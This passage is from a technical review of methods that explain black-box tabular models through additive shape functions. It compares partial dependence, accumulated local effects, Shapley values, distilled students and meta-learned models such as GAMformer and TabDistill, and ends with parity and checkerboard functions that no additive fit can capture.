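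Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 simulated datasets. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated R² of 0.965 to 0.975 against a theoretical limit of 0.972. Their ALE curves were close to the true curves every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, repeated this simulation with a regression method and got curves that closely matched ALE's. They call a method "pragmatically stable" if it gives the same decomposition for any two functions that agree wherever data can occur, a requirement that partial dependence does not meet.

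However, these comparisons measure the curves against the formula that generated the data. Partial dependence described the tree accurately, since the tree does predict high values in the empty corner. If nobody will use the model on cases in that corner, ALE or regression gives a better description.

### Shapley values as shape functions

Analysts also use *Shapley values*, which divide a single prediction F(x) among the inputs. They come from game theory, and Lundberg and Lee popularised them in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the model's average output and fixes the inputs one at a time at their values in x, until the output is F(x). An input's Shapley value is the change in the average output when that input is fixed, averaged over all possible orders. The Shapley values therefore add up to the prediction minus the average output.

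There are two common ways to treat the inputs that haven't been fixed yet. In the *interventional* version, they vary as they do in the whole dataset, as in partial dependence. In the *observational* version, they vary as they do among cases that share the values fixed so far.

For an additive function, fixing input j changes the interventional average by fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ, no matter the order in which the inputs are fixed. The Shapley value is therefore the centred shape function at xⱼ, even if the inputs are correlated. If all cells in the first price table are weighted equally, the Shapley value of floor area for the 100 m² house at 5 km is +20, the same as on the curve.

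*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, by Bordt and von Luxburg, proves this and gives the rule for functions with interactions. An input's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of every pair interaction it takes part in, a third of every such three-way interaction, and so on. For interventional Shapley values, these main effects and interactions are built from partial dependence. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) derive both partial dependence plots and interventional Shapley values from a single decomposition in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*.

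In the second price table, for example, a house of 140 m² at 1 km has main effects of +160 for area and +100 for distance and an interaction of +40, which give Shapley values of 180 for area and 120 for distance. At 15 km the interaction is −40, so the Shapley value for area is 140. A plot of the Shapley value for area against floor area therefore shows different values at 140 m², whereas an additive function would give a single curve.

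Bordt and von Luxburg note that a single set of Shapley values doesn't show whether the values come from main effects or from interactions. An input that takes part in several interactions can even have a Shapley value of zero, if their contributions cancel.

In the observational version, the link to shape functions holds only when the inputs are independent. Let F = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are standard normal with correlation 0.5. Once x₁ is fixed, x₂ averages 0.5x₁, so the average output is 1.5x₁. Averaging the contribution of x₁ over both orders of adding the inputs gives it a Shapley value of 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂, which depends on x₂ even though F has no interaction. The interventional value is x₁.

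Tan and colleagues turn an input's Shapley values into one curve by averaging them over all cases with the same value of that input. For the product x₁x₂ with correlation 0.5, the interventional Shapley value of x₁ is (x₁x₂ − 0.5)/2, and averaging it at each x₁ gives 0.25x₁² up to a constant. This matches the ALE curve, but only because the average of x₂ at each x₁ is proportional to x₁ in this example.

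### Distilling neural networks into curves

Before 2018, researchers had distilled black-box models into decision trees and rules, and had obtained additive curves mostly by averaging. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan and colleagues combined distillation with additive curves by training additive student models on the outputs of neural networks. Their main teacher network had two hidden layers of 512 units, and a smaller one had a single hidden layer of 8. One student used boosted trees and the other cubic splines.

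The first test used a known function, a sum of curved functions each taking one of eight inputs. The data also contained two inputs with no effect. The large network learned the function with a typical error of 0.14, and the small one with an error of 0.48. The students reproduced the large network to within 0.08 and the small one to within 0.14.

The curves from the large network matched the true curves except where the true curves changed sharply. The curves from the small network followed only the general outline. So each student's curves showed what its teacher had learned, including its mistakes. Tan and colleagues confirmed this by picking points where the large network's curves differed from the true ones, and found that the network's own error rose to 0.17 there.

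They then added three interactions to the function, and the students' error rose to 0.35. One was x₁x₂, with independent inputs between −1 and 1. This product has no main effects, so the curve for x₂ did not change. Another was |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|, which averages 1/(2|x₄| + 1) over x₃, so the curve for x₄ gained an upward-pointing cusp of that shape. Inputs without interactions kept their correct curves.

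The next test used five real datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare | 17,000 | 12 | Number of bicycles rented |
| Loan | 42,506 | 22 | Risk score from an online lender |
| Magic | 19,000 | 10 | Two-class classification |
| Pneumonia | 14,199 | 46 | Death from pneumonia |
| FICO | 9,861 | 24 | Credit risk |

Tan and colleagues compared the students with partial dependence, averaged Shapley values, and a gradient-based curve made by multiplying each input by the network's slope and averaging the results. The table gives the large network's fidelity error, which is the root mean squared difference between the sum of the curves and the network's output. Lower errors are better, but the scale differs between datasets.

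| Method | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree student | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Spline student | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The students had the lowest error on every dataset. This is expected because they minimise squared error, which is what the table reports, so the size of the gap is more informative than the ranking. The choice of method hardly matters on FICO, but partial dependence has more than twice the students' error on Loan. Tan and colleagues found the partial dependence curves much too smooth.

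An additive student can have a low error compared with other additive methods even when the network it approximates is not additive. On Bikeshare, the network's error in predicting the true outcome was 0.38, and the students' was 0.98. On Magic, the AUC fell from 94.1% for the network to 90.8% for the tree student. On Pneumonia and FICO, the students were as accurate as their teachers, so the interactions in those networks did not noticeably improve the predictions.

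The Shapley values for each case add up to the network's prediction, and their error on Bikeshare was 0.37. Averaging them into one curve per input raised the error to 1.02, because averaging discards the interactions.

Gradients can fail much more badly. On Magic, the gradient curves for the small network had a fidelity error of 35.4, compared with about 1.1 for the students. About 99% of the gradients were between −5.6 and 6, but 16 had absolute values above 1,000, and these ruined the averages.

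### Finding planted patterns and unexpected ones

On real data the true curves are unknown, so Tan and colleagues built known patterns into the networks and checked whether the students recovered them. For the pneumonia data, they trained a network on inputs that medical experts had divided into ranges, for example by replacing the exact respiration rate with a category. They trained the students on the original continuous values and the network's outputs, without the ranges. The students' curves for respiration rate and blood oxygen still had steps at the experts' boundaries. In the bicycle data, they added 1 to the outcome whenever humidity was between 55 and 65 and retrained the network. The student's curve for humidity rose by about 1 in that range.

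Tan and colleagues also used the curves to check a network that predicts credit risk. The organisers of the FICO challenge had specified the direction in which the prediction should move for 16 of the inputs. The network's prediction moved in that direction for 15 of them, but it rose with the number of months since the applicant's latest credit account, when it should have fallen. They verified this by changing that input for every applicant and querying the network directly, and the prediction increased for 70% of applicants. The curve matched the network's behaviour for most applicants, but a single curve can't show that the prediction didn't rise for the other 30%.

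In another experiment, they drew the curves repeatedly while a network was training on medical data. Much of the overfitting took the form of overconfidence, with log-odds that became too large in both directions, rather than the bumpier curves they had expected.

In the expanded study, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan and colleagues conclude that distillation generally gives the most accurate additive description, but that descriptions with explicit interactions, such as trees, tend to be even more accurate.

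### Regression with a measure of what is missing

Later regression methods report how much of the black box their curves leave out. *Maximum Interpretation Decomposition*, which Iwasawa and Matsumori devised and Asashiba and colleagues implemented in the midr package, fits all terms up to a chosen number of inputs by least squares. It then reports the *uninterpreted variation ratio*,

U = E[(F − sum of the terms)²] / Var(F).

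With one-input terms only, the smallest possible U is 1 minus the additive share, so it would be 0.36 for the product with correlation 0.5. Any pair terms must meet the same zero-average condition as in purification. If several solutions fit equally well, the method takes the one whose terms have the smallest total squared size. If two inputs are identical, it therefore splits their effect equally between them.

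Asashiba and colleagues demonstrate the package on a small neural network. They trained the network on 2,000 simulated cases with ten inputs, of which five affect the outcome and only two interact. A surrogate with ten curves and 45 pair terms had a ratio of 0.0012 on the training inputs and 0.0053 on new ones. Both are small, as expected for a function without higher-order interactions. But the ratio was more than four times as high on new inputs, so the surrogate had overfitted the network's outputs. Checking this requires querying the network but no labels, so there is little reason to report only the training figure.

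The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of inputs. With 16 inputs and 10,000 rows, the regression has 3,400 unknowns. Five of the six numerical solvers that Asashiba and colleagues tried took between 18 and 55 seconds, and the sixth took half an hour.

Ferrere and colleagues use a method from the same family, regression on polynomials divided by the density. For each result, they report the fidelity and the largest remaining violation of hierarchical orthogonality. A surrogate could have high fidelity while its interaction terms still contained main effects, and the size of the violation would reveal this.

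### Orthogonality by level, and a study of streams

Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid (2024), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, replace hierarchical orthogonality with a condition that is easier to compute. Under *stacked orthogonality*, the sum of all pair terms must be uncorrelated with the sum of all main effects, the sum of all three-way terms must be uncorrelated with everything below it, and so on. Individual terms on the same level may still be correlated. Their method has three steps:

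1. Choose input rows, either from the training data or from another distribution of interest, and query the black box.
2. Fit a neural additive model to the outputs, with separate networks for single inputs and for groups of inputs.
3. Starting with the largest groups, regress the sum of the terms on each level on the functions available at lower levels. Move the part that those functions can explain down to them.

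The last step needs no retraining. It also makes the variances add up by level, so Köhler and colleagues can report the fractions of the black box's variance due to main effects (I₁) and to pairs (I₂). If the networks are flexible enough, I₁ is the additive share.

The two kinds of orthogonality can give different main effects. In the earlier example where x₃ usually equals the product of x₁ and x₂, the function x₁x₂ has no main effects under hierarchical orthogonality. Under stacked orthogonality, x₃ has the main effect 0.8x₃, as in a least-squares surrogate, even though the function doesn't depend on x₃.

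Köhler and colleagues object to partial dependence because it extrapolates and can hide interactions. They also object to ALE, citing a finding by Grömping that it does not generally show the straight lines in a linear model. Since ALE is exact for additive functions, this can only happen when the linear model contains products of inputs. They say their own method preserves the lines, but regression also produces curves that the formula doesn't contain. For example, when the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.5, an exact least-squares projection turns x₁x₂ into 0.4x₁² + 0.4x₂².

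Their application uses a random forest from an earlier study of streams around Chesapeake Bay in the eastern United States. The forest predicts an index of stream health, from 0 to 100, that is based on small animals living on the stream bed. Its inputs describe climate, land use and the surrounding area, and its predictions are meant to guide policy and to estimate stream health at sites that nobody has surveyed. In a 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, Schmid reported an I₁ of 0.908, so the curves for inputs such as forest cover, urban development and rainfall account for about 91% of the variance in the forest's predictions. In the published article, Kohler, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) describe the results as plausible, which is a weaker test than recovering the planted patterns in the pneumonia data.

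Schmid adds two limits. The curves explain the forest, not the streams, so they are useful only if the forest predicts well. With many inputs, there are too many possible groups, so the analyst has to choose which terms to model separately and combine the rest into one large remainder. Schmid also argues that the surrogate should fit the outputs as closely as possible, since they contain no noise. That holds for the sampled rows, but the midr example shows that a surrogate can fit those rows and still be less accurate between them.

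### Training an additive model to output Shapley values

Computing Shapley values exactly takes a number of averages that doubles with every additional input. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use the link with additive models to avoid repeating this for every case. They train an additive model, with interaction terms if necessary, whose terms directly give the observational Shapley values. Each training step works as follows:

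1. Take a row and draw a random set of inputs to keep visible. Sets with very few or nearly all of the inputs come up more often, following a weighting from the theory of Shapley values.
2. Use as the target the average output of the black box given only the visible inputs.
3. Add up only those terms whose inputs are all visible, and adjust them to reduce the squared difference from the target.

Hiding inputs resolves the ambiguity between main effects and interactions, which remains in ordinary training because the loss depends only on the sum of all terms. When only x₁ is visible, its term alone has to match the average output given x₁. After training, a single pass through the model gives all the terms, and Bordt and von Luxburg's rule converts them into Shapley values. In simulations, this approximated the Shapley values better than FastSHAP, an earlier method that trains an unrestricted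 network to output them. However, the target in step 2 is hard to obtain because few rows share the same values of several inputs.

Enouen and Liu also propose a test of whether Shapley values adequately summarize a black-box model. The analyst trains an additive model on the same data. If the additive model matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, the Shapley values can generally be trusted. If it does neither, they probably hide important interactions.

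When predicting bicycle rentals, a neural network left 6.6% of the variance unexplained and an additive model left 17.4%. Adding a few low-order interactions to the additive model reduced its figure to 6.2%. The most important interaction was between the hour and whether it was a working day. When predicting tree species from the features of a plot of land, an additive model was right 72.4% of the time, a neural network 80.4%, and an additive model with low-order interactions 82.2%.

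The gap was much larger for photographs of birds. Enouen and Liu fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise 200 species, and it reached 65.0% accuracy. A model that added up separate contributions from small patches of the image reached 33.2%. Allowing interactions within three-by-three blocks of patches raised this to 46.8%. Enouen and Liu take the gap as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify the image network, although they note that a better additive design might close part of it.

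The test has two weaknesses. First, an additive model trained on the labels can match the black box's accuracy but compute a different function, so comparing the two models' outputs is safer than comparing their accuracy. Second, passing the test doesn't guarantee that observational Shapley values are simple. The function x₁ + x₂ with correlated inputs passes perfectly, but the observational value of x₁ depends on x₂. This follows from Enouen and Liu's theorem that, with correlated inputs, some additive functions have interactions in the observational decomposition.

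## Meta-learned models that output or guide the decomposition

All the methods so far start from scratch with each new dataset or black box. *Meta-learning* trains a network in advance on a very large number of datasets, so that the network can turn a new dataset into an answer in a single pass, without any fitting. The similar word "metamodel" means a model of a model. Every surrogate is a metamodel, including the symbolic metamodels that describe a black box with a formula, but analysts usually fit a surrogate to one black box at a time.

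A meta-learned network can output the shape functions directly, as GAMformer does. It can also be used as a teacher to identify which terms to include in an interpretable model, as in TabDistill.

### Training on invented tables

Both methods build on *tabular foundation models*. These are transformers, the type of network behind large language models, pretrained on many tables so that they can predict on a new table without retraining. The best known, TabPFN, takes a table of labelled rows and some unlabelled rows, and predicts the missing labels. Olsen and Christensen (2026) report in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* that it was pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets.

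For each synthetic dataset, a program draws a random rule, generates a table from it and hides some of the labels. Training adjusts the network to predict the hidden labels. The *prior* is the range of rules and how often each kind is drawn. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) notes that such a network's performance depends on how well its prior matches the task.

*TabPFN* (2025), which explains the network to statisticians, interprets its predictions as approximate Bayesian inference. Suppose two rules fit the labelled rows equally well and are equally common in the prior, but one gives a hidden value of 0 and the other gives 10. A network that minimises squared error should predict 5, which neither rule gives, because its average squared error would be 25, compared with 50 for predicting 0 or 10. More labelled rows usually rule out more of the alternative rules.

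### How GAMformer produces its curves

Mueller, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *GAMformer*, which they revised in February 2026, apply this approach to additive models. Their network reads a labelled table and returns a GAM:

1. It divides the range of each input into 64 bins that contain roughly equal numbers of rows.
2. It converts each cell of the table into a list of 512 numbers that encodes the cell's bin and the row's label.
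3. It passes these lists through 12 layers of *attention*, an operation that updates each list using a weighted mixture of the others. The layers alternate between mixing across the inputs of one row and mixing across the rows of one input.
4. For each input, it averages the lists of all rows in the same class. A small decoder network turns each average into 64 numbers, one per bin, which are the shape function for that class.
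5. To predict the label of a new row, it looks up one number per input, adds them and converts the sums into probabilities.

After step 4, the transformer is no longer needed. With ten inputs and two classes, the model is a list of 1,280 numbers. Binning loses little accuracy when the curves are smooth. If an input is uniform and its true shape function is a straight line, the best 64-step approximation loses 1/64² of the curve's variance, or about 0.02%.

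GAMformer has 50.8 million parameters and trained for 25 days on one processor. Each training table had 500 rows and between one and ten inputs, although another passage of the paper mentions 100 inputs. Random causal graphs, in which some variables determine others, generated 96% of the tables. To make each of these tables, the program feeds random noise through a graph, then picks some of the variables as inputs and one as the label. The other 4% of tables came from Gaussian processes, which generate random smooth functions.

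Training scores the network only on how well the sums of values looked up in its shape functions predict the held-out labels, even when the rule that generated a table's labels is not additive. It never uses correct shape functions. GAMformer therefore learns to find a useful additive approximation, which is also what an analyst wants from a black box with interactions.

The design also gives two identical inputs the same curve, because reordering the inputs only reorders the curves, and swapping identical columns leaves the table unchanged. This even split is only a convention, as it is with boosted trees at a low learning rate.

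### How well it works on labels

Mueller and colleagues compared GAMformer with the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) on simulated yes-or-no labels that follow a linear rule. Each cell of the table gives the EBM's AUC first and GAMformer's second.

| Rows | 8 inputs | 16 inputs | 32 inputs | 64 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.49 |
| 128 | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.77 |
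| 512 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.95 |

Across all 30 combinations, GAMformer was ahead in 25, tied in three and behind in two. It did well even with 64 inputs, far more than the ten in its training tables, as long as there were enough rows. With 64 inputs and only 32 rows, it was no better than guessing. A linear rule may also suit GAMformer particularly well, because its curves were smoother than the EBM's. Mueller and colleagues attribute this smoothness to a possible bias from pretraining.

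On 30 real classification datasets with up to 2,000 rows, GAMformer had a better average rank than the EBM without pair terms and did significantly better than a spline-based GAM. TabPFN, which has no additive restriction, ranked first.

GAMformer can include a pair term if the analyst adds the product of two inputs as an extra column. On a dataset where the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, adding this column raised GAMformer's AUC from 0.42 to 0.95. The analyst has to choose the pairs separately. Mueller and colleagues do this with FAST, a standard heuristic.

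GAMformer's main case study is predicting deaths in intensive care from the MIMIC-II database. GAMformer and the EBM both found that the risk rises at very low and very high heart rates. Both curves also drop sharply where a measure of lung function is about 325, the average used to fill in missing measurements. Doctors tend to skip this test for healthier patients, so the patients with filled-in values had a lower risk. GAMformer isolated these patients precisely, so its smoothness did not hide the drop.

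However, the charts give each method its own vertical axis, which makes the curves look more alike than they are. For patients with AIDS, GAMformer's axis runs from −0.05 to 0.05 in log-odds, while the EBM's runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Two methods can estimate the same direction for an effect but sizes that differ by a large factor.

GAMformer also stops benefiting from additional data at about 1,000 rows, twice the size of its training tables. The EBM keeps improving and is more accurate than GAMformer on larger samples. Mueller and colleagues trained a separate version of GAMformer for numeric outcomes and tested it on California house prices. Its typical error was about $68,200, 18% higher than the EBM's $58,000, although they describe the EBM's error as "slightly lower".

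### Replacing the labels with a black box's outputs

An analyst could use GAMformer for additive distillation in a single pass by keeping the usual input rows and replacing the labels with a black box's outputs. Mueller and colleagues tested GAMformer only on labels, and nobody appears to have published a test on black-box outputs.

GAMformer might work well for some black boxes, but unlike partial dependence, accumulated local effects and regression, it is not guaranteed to recover the parts of a black box that is exactly additive. Its curves depend partly on its prior, and querying the black box for more than about 1,000 rows may not correct any errors this causes.

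One risk is that the black box's outputs don't resemble the synthetic labels. Those labels contain noise, so the network may smooth away a small but real jump in the black box. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025) shows that such networks can behave strangely on unusual tables. The first version of TabPFN did not detect simple periodic patterns, and its predictions moved towards 50% as the number of cycles grew. In another test, it received one example of each of two classes. Repeating one example made the network more confident in the other class on the other class's side of the line.

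Exact outputs are not necessarily a problem, though. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the second version of TabPFN with Gaussian processes, a standard method for such functions, on noise-free values of 29 mathematical test functions with 10, 30 or 100 inputs. The Gaussian process had a significantly lower error in 40 of the 87 comparisons and TabPFN in 37. TabPFN more often ranked the points correctly. But the benchmark tested prediction, and accurate predictions don't provide shape functions.

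A different problem arises when a black box returns only a hard label, such as "yes" or "no", without the score behind it. GAMformer's curve can then describe the decisions correctly without recovering the score. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the score is x₁ + x₂² and the answer is yes whenever it is above 0. The score rises steadily with x₁, but GAMformer's curve for x₁ is flat where x₁ is above 0, because the answer there is always yes.

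Hard labels also don't determine the height of the curves. If the sign of a sum predicts every label, doubling all the curves gives the same decisions. In the linear example with three inputs, GAMformer and the EBM both classified the test data perfectly, although their curves had quite different heights. An analyst who can get scores should use them with the numeric version of GAMformer, although that version is less accurate on the evidence so far.

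GAMformer does not estimate the error in individual curves. Mueller and colleagues ran it on 30 random samples of the data to show how much the curves vary. But all the runs use the same network weights, so an error caused by pretraining could appear in all of them without making the curves vary more.

### Networks that have read a black box's outputs

Researchers have tested other meta-learned networks on black boxes, with mixed results. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN to estimate the black box's average output when only some inputs are known. They keep only the columns for those inputs and use the black box's outputs as labels. With a single column, this gives the conditional mean curve. Repeating it for every set of inputs gives the observational Shapley values. With 14 inputs there are 16,384 sets, but TabPFN doesn't have to be retrained for each one.

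TabPFN gave the best results on three of five real datasets, all with smooth black boxes. On abalone data with eight inputs, it had about 3% lower error than the best earlier method and cut the running time from 12 hours to 4 minutes, although the two methods ran on different hardware.

TabPFN did less well when the black box consisted of decision trees, though Olsen and Christensen call the difference slight. On wine data, however, its lowest error score was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forests fitted separately to each set.

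They also tried giving TabPFN the complete table once and marking the unknown inputs as missing in each query. This worked very badly. On the abalone data with seven inputs, TabPFN 2.5's error score rose from about 1.1 to more than 5. They suspect that the pretraining tables rarely had entire columns missing. Adding rows with such gaps to the table greatly improved the results.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich's *ExplainerPFN* (2026) comes closer to the use proposed for GAMformer. The network takes a table of inputs and a black box's predictions, and returns an estimated Shapley value for each input in each row. To train it, they fitted a small neural network to each of many synthetic tables and used the small network's Shapley values as the correct answers.

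On 11 real datasets with random forests as the black boxes, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's estimates and the true Shapley values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. TabPFN, given ten rows with their correct Shapley values and used to predict the rest, did better than ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11 datasets. ExplainerPFN often found the direction of an effect but misjudged its size, and it became less accurate as the number of inputs grew.

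Some of this error is unavoidable without further queries. Two black boxes can give the same predictions on every row of a table but use the inputs differently, for instance if two inputs are always equal in the data. Their true Shapley values differ, but the network receives the same table for both and so must give the same answer. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore aim for the attribution that is most plausible given the data. GAMformer would have the same limitation. An analyst who can query the black box can avoid it by choosing rows in which the inputs vary independently.

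Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, introduce ShapPFN, a network that predicts by adding a base value and one contribution per input, which serve as the attributions. Each contribution depends on the whole row, so the model is not additive and an input's effect can't be drawn as a single curve. The contributions agree closely with Shapley values from a standard method (R² of 0.96) and take 0.06 seconds to compute, compared with 610 seconds for that method. ShapPFN is useful for explaining its own predictions, but it doesn't decompose other models.

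### TabDistill

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, take only the interactions from a foundation model. Their method, TabDistill, dates from April 2026 and works as follows:

1. Give TabPFN the labelled table.
2. For each row, use SPEX, which masks different combinations of inputs and queries the model, to find the largest interactions.
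3. Count how often each interaction appears across all rows and keep the most frequent ones.
4. Fit an EBM to the original labels with these interactions as extra terms.

TabPFN guides the choice of interactions, but the final EBM doesn't copy its predictions. If one of the chosen interactions is useless, the EBM can learn a nearly flat term for it.

TabPFN can represent interactions that no sum of curves can capture. McCarter tested its second version on parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even. With ten inputs, parity is a single ten-way interaction. Given 127 of the 1,024 possible rows, TabPFN predicted the rest with more than 99% accuracy.

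Jia and colleagues also tested TabPFN on hard labels from another model. They trained decision trees with one to ten levels, replaced the original labels with the trees' decisions, and gave the new labels to TabPFN and an EBM. TabPFN reproduced the decisions more accurately than the EBM at every depth. It can therefore imitate some black boxes from hard labels alone, although the imitation is also a black box.

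Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST, which considers only pairs of inputs, and RuleFit, which takes rules from a random forest. The main comparison used 79 datasets (35 for regression and 44 for classification), each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten inputs. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better, based on absolute error for regression and F1 score for classification.

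| Task and number of interactions | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| Regression, 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| Regression, average over 1 to 8 | 3.52 | 4.64 | 5.16 |
| Classification, 1 | 2.77 | 3.66 | 4.43 |
| Classification, 8 | 3.00 | 3.66 | 3.89 |
| Classification, average over 1 to 8 | 3.05 | 3.81 | 4.31 |

TabDistill was usually ahead, especially in regression with one interaction. FAST had a slightly better AUC with five or six interactions. But the ranks exaggerate TabDistill's lead. Seven of the nine ranked methods are variants of TabDistill, and they often select the same interaction. The nine ranks would add up to 45 without ties, but they add up to only 22 for regression with one interaction, so tied methods must share the better rank. A baseline that does slightly worse than all seven variants then ranks eighth.

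The errors can be very close. In a case study on used Fiat 500 prices, the average error was 536 for TabDistill, 540 for FAST and 546 for RuleFit. TabDistill also found an interaction between latitude, longitude and whether the car is a sport model. The four-point test for latitude and longitude, applied to the median prices in thousands of dollars, gives 5.9 − 5.8 − 5.7 + 5.5 = −0.1 for sport models and 9.4 − 9.3 − 9.39 + 9.8 = 0.51 for the others. These results differ, so the medians contain a three-way interaction. However, the paper gives no sampling error for the medians, and TabDistill's error is less than 1% lower than FAST's.

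The stability test measures how many of its eight interactions each method still chooses when it has fewer samples. With 200 samples, TabDistill chose 82% of the interactions that it chose with 500, compared with 55% for FAST and 50% for RuleFit. With 100 samples, TabDistill (60%) and FAST (58%) were about equal. Each method is compared only with its own earlier choices, so a method could be stable and wrong. The paper describes the samples both as data and as SPEX queries. FAST makes no such queries, so the methods' results may not be directly comparable.

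TabDistill is most useful when there is a dataset but no black box to explain. If a black box already exists, SPEX can query it directly, and putting TabPFN in between would only add TabPFN's errors. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method can pass on false interactions from the teacher and that the queries take a lot of compute on large datasets.

A foundation model can also provide training targets. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) fit one linear rule to the probabilities predicted by TabICLv2, an alternative to TabPFN, and then fit a local correction for each new case from similar rows. To generate each target, they withhold that row's label so that TabICLv2 can't simply repeat the label. The combined rule was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2 on average over 386 evaluations. However,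 the correction differs from case to case, so the combined rule has no fixed shape functions.

### One pass or an ordinary fit?

For a single black box, GAMformer saves almost no time. It takes 0.17 seconds per dataset, while an EBM takes 0.65. Both need the black box's output for every row, and these queries can easily take longer than the fitting. Mueller and colleagues estimate that GAMformer has to process 7.7 million datasets before its lower emissions per run offset those of its pretraining. Meta-learning saves much more time when one explanation requires thousands of fits, as with Shapley values.

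Ordinary regression also directly minimises the error on the black box being explained. GAMformer's training minimised the average loss over synthetic tables, which gives no guarantee for any one table. GAMformer may still do better when queries are scarce, because a good prior can fill gaps that a flexible regression would fill with arbitrary curves. Nobody has measured how many queries it takes for any such advantage to disappear on black-box outputs.

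GAMformer's curves are easy to check. An analyst can query the black box on new rows, add up the curves and calculate the fidelity, as with any other surrogate. The same check is of little use for ExplainerPFN, because its last processing step forces the attributions in each row to add up to the prediction minus the baseline, even if they give the credit to the wrong inputs.

A further check can show whether low fidelity is due to GAMformer or to interactions in the black box. It subtracts the sum of the curves from the black box's outputs and averages the remainders in each bin of each input. These averages are all zero for the best least-squares step functions. If the remainders average +5 among the largest houses, for example, the curves are too low there, and an additive model could do better. Adding the averages to the curves, one input at a time, is backfitting starting from GAMformer's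 output. Once the averages reach zero, any remaining error comes from interactions or from detail within the bins.

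## Functions that defeat additive recovery

For some black boxes, even the best additive fit has a large error, because no sum of curves can represent them. Sometimes the function has no additive part, so every curve is flat. In other cases an additive part exists but is misleading, because it averages over groups of cases that behave differently. An additive part can also be accurate for most inputs but badly wrong for a few that matter.

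### Parity

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If the four combinations are equally likely, the output averages ½ whether the first bit is 0 or 1, and the same is true for the second bit. Both main effects are therefore zero, and the closest additive function is the constant ½.

*Parity* extends this to d bits, with an output of 1 when the number of ones is odd. If any d − 1 bits are fixed, the output still depends on the last one and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average is ½. The average is the same when fewer bits are fixed, so every component with fewer than d inputs is zero, apart from the constant. For ten bits, a model with all terms of up to nine inputs has 1,023 free coefficients to fit a table of 1,024 rows, but its best fit is still the constant ½, which explains none of the variance.

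When bits are more often 1 than 0, an additive model can capture more of their parity, but this helps only when there are few bits. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.8, the main effects explain 53% of the variance of XOR but less than 0.1% of the variance of ten-bit parity.

### Random examples and free queries

Suppose a function computes the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible subsets. How hard it is to find the right one depends on whether the analyst has only random examples or can choose the inputs.

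Most learning methods rely on averages over the examples. Backfitting averages remainders, a decision tree compares the average labels on either side of a split, and a neural network trained on large batches follows an average gradient. Computer scientists call such methods *statistical query algorithms*. When the labels are +1 and −1, one such average is the correlation between the label and a function b(x) with values between −1 and 1. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of b with all 10³⁰ parities therefore add up to at most 1, and no more than a million of the correlations can exceed 0.001 in size.

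For every other subset, the measured correlation looks like zero at that accuracy. One average can therefore rule out at most about a million subsets, and the search needs roughly 10²⁴ averages. More examples make each average more accurate but don't indicate which subset to test next. A small hidden subset is easier to find, since there are only 4,950 pairs among 100 bits. Ten-bit parity has only 1,024 candidate subsets, so TabPFN's success in completing a parity table of that size doesn't contradict the result.

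Gaussian elimination avoids the limit because it doesn't use averages. Each noise-free example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than 100 random examples usually determine the subset. A few wrong labels are enough to make this method fail.

The subset is easy to find if the analyst can query a noiseless black box on any input. The analyst records the output for one input, then flips its bits one at a time. The output changes exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the subset, so 101 queries identify the subset. The total Sobol' index also finds these bits, without assuming that the function is a parity. Redrawing a bit in the subset at random changes the output half the time, so the bit has a total index of 1, although its main effect is 0. An analyst with query access can therefore learn that the curves are useless and which inputs are responsible,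 but no curve can show how those inputs affect the output.

### Checkerboards

The same construction works for continuous inputs. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg divide the range of each of k inputs into equal strips, number the strips, and return 0 if the sum of the strip numbers is even and 1 otherwise. With two inputs, the result is a chessboard pattern. They describe the function as a single interaction among all k inputs, which is exactly true if the number of strips per input is even. With three strips per input, even-numbered strips cover two thirds of the range, so a two-input board has an additive share of 20%.

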